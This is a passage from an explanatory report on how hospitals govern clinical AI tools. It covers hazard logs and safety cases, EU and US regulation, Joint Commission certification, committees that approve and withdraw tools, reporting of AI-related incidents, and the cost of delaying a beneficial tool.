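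A clinical safety officer needs enough time and authority to refuse approval. The officer can't know everything that happens on a ward, so the quality of the report depends on what nurses, doctors and IT staff contribute. Sujan and colleagues doubt that all developers know the standards well, especially those with a background in AI and little experience with health software. Procurement staff can check this by asking for the hazard log before they discuss the price.

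NHS Digital, which managed both standards at the time of that study, has since become part of NHS England. Because standards change, the hospital's report should state which versions it followed.

### Who is responsible for what

A hazard log can list a control without making clear who has to carry it out. Ryan and colleagues at York developed a way to find such gaps by diagramming statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility: role (a nurse has the task of answering an alarm), causal (a sensor's failure contributes to an injury), legal (a court orders the hospital to pay) and moral (people blame the manager who cut the night shift). Software can cause harm, but nobody can sue it or meaningfully blame it.

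The team then goes through the diagram with a list of guidewords. For the insulin pump, "missing" might reveal that nobody has to tell the pump when a patient stops eating. "Overloaded" might prompt the team to ask whether one nurse can respond to alarms from 12 infusions. "Duplicated" applies when a doctor and a nurse both lower the rate, each unaware of the other's change, and the patient gets too little insulin. "Late" might apply to a blood test that reaches the pump after the patient's condition has changed.

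Ryan and colleagues tried this on a tool they were developing to predict complications of type 2 diabetes. They looked at gaps in the training data, software faults and uninformative explanations. Developers were responsible for some of the remedies. For wrong or disputed predictions, however, Ryan and colleagues usually proposed that the clinician talk to the patient, look at the explanation and rely on clinical expertise. Their analysis suggested that the tool, which was meant to help clinicians, could lengthen consultations and increase the risk clinicians carry.

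The researchers worry that the clinician becomes a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for faults that others introduced. The nurse who asked whether she could blame the pump had the same worry. The researchers give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been distracted and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had also criticised Uber's risk analysis, safety culture and monitoring of drivers, but prosecutors did not hold the company criminally liable.

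A responsibility diagram cannot settle who deserves blame, and Ryan and colleagues admit that such judgements may be highly subjective. They have checked the method mainly through expert review, so whether it prevents accidents is not yet known. The diagram does make it easy to see the weakness of a safety case that relies on the clinician to notice most hazards. The hospital can then count how many things it expects one person to notice during a shift, and ask that person whether this is possible.

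### When a safety case expires

A safety case is valid only as long as its description of the setting is true. If managers assign each nurse two patients at night, the results of the alarm drills no longer apply, even though the insulin pump has not changed, because the drills were based on one nurse per patient. If the hospital buys different feeding pumps, the signal needs new tests. If the manufacturer updates the software, the old silent trial covers a version the hospital no longer uses.

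Workflow can change without any formal decision. Nurses may start disconnecting feeding tubes for a new washing routine, or doctors may stop reading recommendations they have learned to distrust. An annual review could miss these changes for months. The hospital can instead list in advance the changes that suspend its approval of the tool, such as new staffing levels, equipment or software versions. It can watch for other changes by tracking missed alarms and how often doctors overrule the tool.

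Somebody also has to check whether a change affects the safety case. The manager who rewrites the night rota may not know about the alarm drills, and the IT employee who installs an update may not know which tests it invalidates. The hospital could require both to notify the clinical safety officer before such a change takes effect. The officer can then decide whether to repeat a test, add a temporary control or return to setting the pump by hand, which is safe only if the nurses have kept practising it.

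## What regulators and accreditors ask of hospitals, and what hospitals do

England requires a safety case from the hospital as well as from the manufacturer. The European Union and the United States also divide the work between the developer, which designs and tests the software, and the deployer, which puts it into use. Regulators mostly examine the developer's part. The rules for the hospital's part are newer and looser, and some are not yet in force.

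When a regulator approves a sepsis alert for adults in emergency departments, it judges the manufacturer's evidence for that use. It does not know who will carry the alert phone on a given night, how quickly the laboratory will return a blood count, or how many alerts the staff can answer. No regulator could test these conditions for every buyer, and they might change with the next rota. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, warns American hospitals that even approved software may require large changes to workflow, which can disrupt established processes and lead to errors. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and the coalition develops guidance with care providers, technology companies and patient groups.

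### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems duties of their own. High-risk systems include AI medical devices in class IIa and above, which include most software for diagnosis or treatment decisions.

Under Article 26, a hospital must use such a system according to the manufacturer's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system endangers people, and tell the manufacturer about serious incidents. Before staff start working with the system, the hospital as their employer must inform them and their representatives.

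If a hospital names a night nurse to oversee an alert but does not allow her to override it or call a senior doctor, it has not given her the authority that the Act requires. The duty to inform staff is weaker and does not guarantee their early involvement, because a hospital can meet it with a notice shortly before launch, when the tool's purpose and design are already fixed.

Hospitals also have more time to comply than they expected. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the rules for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes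 the triage of emergency patients, so one hospital may have to meet both deadlines. The law firm explains that the technical standards, guidance and assessment bodies needed for the rules were not ready.

Tools already in use may be free of the duties for longer, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies this grace period. A hospital that waits for a legal duty before monitoring an old sepsis model could therefore leave it unmonitored for a long time.

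MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, says in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that it had asked for a different change, a single procedure under the existing device rules instead of two parallel sets of requirements. The complaint about duplication is reasonable, and the amendment lets the European Commission reduce the overlap. But device law mostly regulates manufacturers, so moving all the requirements there might also have removed duties from hospitals.

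### Tools that hospitals build themselves

A hospital that writes its own software is both developer and deployer. European device law exempts such software from the usual conformity assessment if the hospital meets standards for safety and quality management. The hospital may use the tool only in-house and on a non-industrial scale, and only if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The exemption makes it easier to fit a tool to one hospital's routines but removes an outside check.

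Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation*, propose a procedure for in-house projects called EURAID (European Responsible AI Development). The group includes people from German hospitals, the federal health ministry, an insurers' association and the trade union ver.di. They want the management board, employee representatives, quality managers and the project team to agree on the tool's goals before anyone develops it. The team, which includes clinicians and future users, then uses these goals to write a statement of purpose, specifying which patients the tool is for and what it should do for them. One person, the "AI-System Owner", leads the team and is responsible for the tool's performance and safety.

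Early agreement matters because each group can stop or spoil the project later. Management controls the money, and users can ignore the tool. In Germany, employee representatives also have a legal say over systems that monitor staff behaviour or performance. An alert that records how quickly each nurse responds might be such a system. The hospital needs these times to find out whether alerts go unanswered, but nurses may fear that managers will use them in appraisals. An early agreement could let the hospital use the times to check for unanswered alerts but not to appraise staff. Without one, representatives might object when the software is finished, or nurses might dismiss alerts quickly to improve their figures.

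Schönfelder and colleagues warn that promising everyone a part in every decision would slow the work and disappoint people who find they have less influence than they expected. Instead, each group should know in advance when it will have a say and about what.

The EURAID proposal is based on four workshops, with 25, 24, 17 and 5 participants, followed by four months of joint revision. Nobody has compared EURAID projects with others. The paper describes three German projects as examples: a tool for discharge letters, a bedside voice assistant, and a system that predicts falls, pressure ulcers and malnutrition. Managers, IT specialists, clinicians and users helped develop them, but the paper lists no employee representatives or quality managers. The three projects stopped before clinical testing, so they cannot show whether the early agreement that EURAID recommends makes a tool safer.

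### Which software the FDA treats as a device

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or patterns in signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with a patient's medical information or general medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and not rely primarily on it (statute quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy).

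The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these criteria in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), it replaced the 2022 version on 6 January. The examples below come from summaries by the training provider CITI Program and by two law firms, Arnall Golden Gregory in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* and Covington in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

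| Software | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Warning about a drug allergy or interaction | Usually not a device |
| Order set that follows a clinical guideline | Usually not a device |
| Long-term risk of heart disease, based on established clinical data | Can fall outside device regulation |
| A single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate | The FDA does not enforce the device rules if the software meets the other criteria |
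| Prediction of an imminent cardiovascular event | Device |

The main change, in the fourth row, is that software no longer has to offer a list of options to stay outside the device rules. That requirement could push a developer to add a poor option just to avoid regulation, so the new position makes sense. But the change also makes it easier for a doctor to accept the only answer on the screen without considering others.

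Warnings of sepsis or rapid deterioration resemble the last row. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026) says that software that detects sepsis from real-time data remains a device. DocNotes is a personal blog and a weak authority on the law, so a hospital should ask its vendor how it classifies the product and why.

The software must be intended to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, but this requirement does not ensure that they have time to do so. If the software is not a device, the FDA has not reviewed it, and the hospital's local test may be the first independent one.

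*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute and its hospital system, describes federal oversight as split among several agencies. Many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some are not federally regulated at all. Joyce and colleagues also want policymakers to clarify how the rules apply to tools that hospitals build themselves.

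### What the Joint Commission asks

The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI covers any AI tool a hospital uses in care, administration or operations, whether or not it is a medical device. It recommends written policies, a formal governance structure and regular reports to the hospital's board, with someone who has suitable technical expertise leading the work. It also recommends that hospitals tell patients when AI directly affects their care, and ask for consent where relevant.

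Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and checked for bias, and whether it would adjust or test the tool on data similar to the hospital's own. After launch, the hospital should keep checking the tool's performance, more often for tools that influence clinical decisions than for those that help with paperwork. The contract should specify who does this monitoring. The guidance does not require a new committee if an existing quality or safety group can take on the work.

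The coalition has since published playbooks on eight areas, including risk assessment, vendor management and training. Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI unveils governance playbooks for responsible AI adoption* reports that more than 100 healthcare organisations contributed. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) reports that the New Jersey network was the first in the country to earn it.

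The certificate applies to the organisation. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* points out that the programme does not validate individual products. A certified hospital can still choose a bad threshold, though it should have a way to notice the problem.

The requirements are also deliberately loose. William Walders, the commission's chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that his team had considered prescribing who should sit on a governance committee, but dropped the idea because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also be the person fixing the boiler. This keeps certification within reach of small hospitals, but certified hospitals may do very different amounts of checking.

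### How a committee approves, monitors and withdraws a tool

Joyce and colleagues drew on a workshop and conversations with hospitals, developers and regulators to describe how a hospital could organise this work. In their plan, a deployment team proposes the tool and runs it. The team includes someone who knows the affected workflow and someone who knows the software. A separate governance team, with no shared members if possible, reviews the proposal and reports to the hospital's AI committee. The separation is useful because people who have spent a year on a tool are not in a good position to recommend against it.

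The deployment team has to state what the tool is for, list its known risks by severity and likelihood, and supply results from local tests. It also proposes a monitoring plan and names the people responsible for updates and safety decisions. For a general-purpose assistant, the team must define the permitted uses and assess safety across them, which can be far more work than testing a tool that produces a single score.

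The committee doesn't need to examine every tool in this depth. At Bryan Health System, an example in the white paper, a working group first decides whether a proposal needs a full review. If it does, clinical, IT, legal, quality and data groups each apply their own 12-question assessment. The working group then combines their findings into one risk profile.

*AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, recommends explicit thresholds for approval. For example, a committee might approve a deterioration alert only if a silent trial produces no more than four alerts an hour and at least one in five is correct, which are roughly the figures at Duke. It might also set limits that trigger a review, such as alerts doubling within a week or staff leaving a tenth of them unanswered, though these two limits are only illustrations. The committee should choose its limits before launch,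 when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result.

To withdraw a tool, a hospital needs someone with the authority to switch it off, including at night, and another way to do the tool's job. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing this substitute workflow in advance. Switching off an alert may be dangerous if a ward has relied on it for five years and stopped calculating an early-warning score by hand.

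A searchable inventory helps with all three tasks by showing which tools the hospital uses, what each is for and who is accountable for it. Without it, a vendor could add an AI feature in a routine update and nobody on the committee would know. The hospital also has to update the inventory when a responsible employee leaves, or it may list a former employee as the owner of a sepsis alert.

### Why incident reports miss harm from AI

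Hospitals learn about many errors because patients, relatives or staff notice and report them. Joyce and colleagues explain that this works badly for AI because patients and families, who are often the first to detect harm, usually don't know that a tool played a part in their care. Staff may not know either, or may blame something else. Frequent updates can also introduce new errors into a tool that people have come to trust.

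The case of the woman on the surgical ward, described at the beginning, shows how this could happen. If the model had given her a low score, staff would have received no alert on their phones. She might have reached intensive care six hours late, and an incident report might have blamed slow recognition by the night staff. Nobody would have mentioned the missing alert, because staff would not have known to expect one. Errors that staff do see can also be hard to recognise. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that AI can produce plausible but clinically inappropriate answers, and that existing safety systems may not capture these errors. It advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident reports and train risk managers to recognise AI's part in harm.

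Duke has added an AI flag to its ordinary reporting form. When someone ticks it, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. Duke records near misses as well as harm. A separate database collects complaints about usability, unfairness or poor fit with the workflow, which may reveal a problem before it hurts anyone.

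The flag takes little effort, but it depends on the reporter suspecting that AI was involved. To find silent failures, a hospital could instead start from outcomes, by reviewing every unplanned transfer to intensive care in a month and checking what the tool had predicted. The white paper does not report how many events Duke's flag has revealed, and one of its three authors works in the programme that runs it.

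Staff may also be afraid to report problems. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* (2026) describes a poll of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a commercial research firm. Only 38 percent felt safe overriding AI, and 33 percent said they were less willing to report a near miss. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so these figures are not a reliable estimate for nurses in general.

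Just over half of the nurses in the poll also said they had changed the order of care or the timing of their record-keeping to avoid negative flags. A model like CONCERN treats the timing of nurses' entries as a sign of worry. If another system leads nurses to change that timing, the model could become less accurate even if its software stays the same.

Rare failures are hard for one hospital to detect, so the Joint Commission and the coalition recommend confidential reports to an independent organisation that removes the hospital's identity and shares the lessons. *Toward a responsible future* (2024), based on a consultation with more than 200 people from healthcare, industry, government and patient groups, called for national safety monitoring. The American College of Radiology already collects results from certain AI tools in a registry and reports back to participants. Hospitals may hesitate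 to share failures that could lead to lawsuits, so Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider legal protection for those that do.

### Practice behind the recommendations

Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI, and they say that many health systems lack the expertise to anticipate its risks. Schönfelder and colleagues cite a figure showing that only 24 percent of healthcare institutions offer AI training programmes.

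A provider's resources strongly affect what it can check. CHCANYS (2026), an association of community health centres in New York State, says that these centres have limited IT, small compliance teams, staff turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors, and that they serve diverse populations at higher risk of AI bias. The centres that most need a local test for bias may therefore be the least able to run one or to make a vendor pay for it.

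The available frameworks offer limited help. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, searched more than 10,000 records and found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems. Only six came from primary studies. On a seven-point scale for implementability, 17 scored three or less, usually because they gave too little detail about resources, obstacles or how to put the advice into practice. Even the framework with the best overall score, a 2024 World Health Organization document, got two out of seven for implementability.

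Eighteen of the 19 frameworks cover validation or evaluation, but only nine cover the tool's integration into care. A hospital that followed one of the other ten could test its sepsis model thoroughly and still have no plan for who should call the doctor. The scores measure what the documents contain, not how well hospitals that use them perform.

One hospital's experience suggests why such documents are hard to write in advance. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 months of AI use at the First Hospital of Hebei Medical University in China. The hospital built three tools itself. One is a chatbot that asks outpatients about their symptoms and sends a summary to the doctor. Another suggests treatments to the cancer team, and the third predicts the blood level of an antidepressant to help with dosing.

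Before wider use, the hospital gave a new laboratory formal responsibility for the tools and registered the cancer system with the national authority. Other problems appeared only in practice. Laboratory data came in inconsistent formats, so staff had to reconcile them by hand for the antidepressant tool. The hospital temporarily suspended one of the three tools because it was unclear who had the authority to change its model. At the end of the period, the hospital was still working out how to document new versions.

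Tian and colleagues conclude that hospitals cannot design governance completely beforehand and have to develop it while using the tools. This fits what happened at Duke, where nurses discovered that they needed to read a patient's record before calling a doctor. But it does not justify leaving obvious questions open, such as who may change a model, which a committee can ask on the first day. A hospital in Hebei put one tool into use before settling that question.

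The account also comes from the hospital's own staff and affiliated researchers, who analysed 17 of its documents and visual materials. It reports more than 24,000 completed chatbot conversations across five departments. That number shows that people used the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool gave doctors reliable information. The account has no data on patient outcomes.

### Delay and paperwork

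The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) illustrates the complaint that committees produce paperwork. It covers dealings with vendors from first evaluation to the end of a product's use, and runs to more than 100 pages, including about 15 of vendor questions. A large hospital can assign the work to a department, but a rural one may have to give it to a nurse manager who would otherwise be on the ward.

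Delaying a tool can also lead to deaths, which a committee will overlook if it counts only the harm from tools it approves. In the CONCERN trial, units with the tool had one fewer death for every 250 patients than units without it. If that effect carried over to a hospital with 20,000 similar patients a year, a six-month delay would mean about 40 deaths that the tool could have prevented.

The same reasoning supports careful review, because deaths can also rise after a launch, as they did with order entry in Pittsburgh. A hospital introducing a tool usually cannot know whether deaths will fall, as with CONCERN, or rise, and a short silent trial and a rehearsal are a much smaller burden than launching a harmful tool.

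No study has shown that hospitals with AI committees harm fewer patients than similar hospitals without them, so the case for committees depends on failures like Pittsburgh's. That case is strong for tools that influence treatment but weak for scheduling software, which is a good reason to sort proposals as Bryan Health does. Hospitals also have reason to spend less time on forms before launch and more on monitoring afterwards, because nobody filling in a form could have predicted Michigan's surge of sepsis alerts in 2020.

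A committee can check whether its reviews are useful by recording how long each decision took, what it changed in each proposal and which tools it later restricted or switched off. If it has changed nothing in two years, the hospital should check whether members are reading the proposals, although the proposals may not have needed changes.
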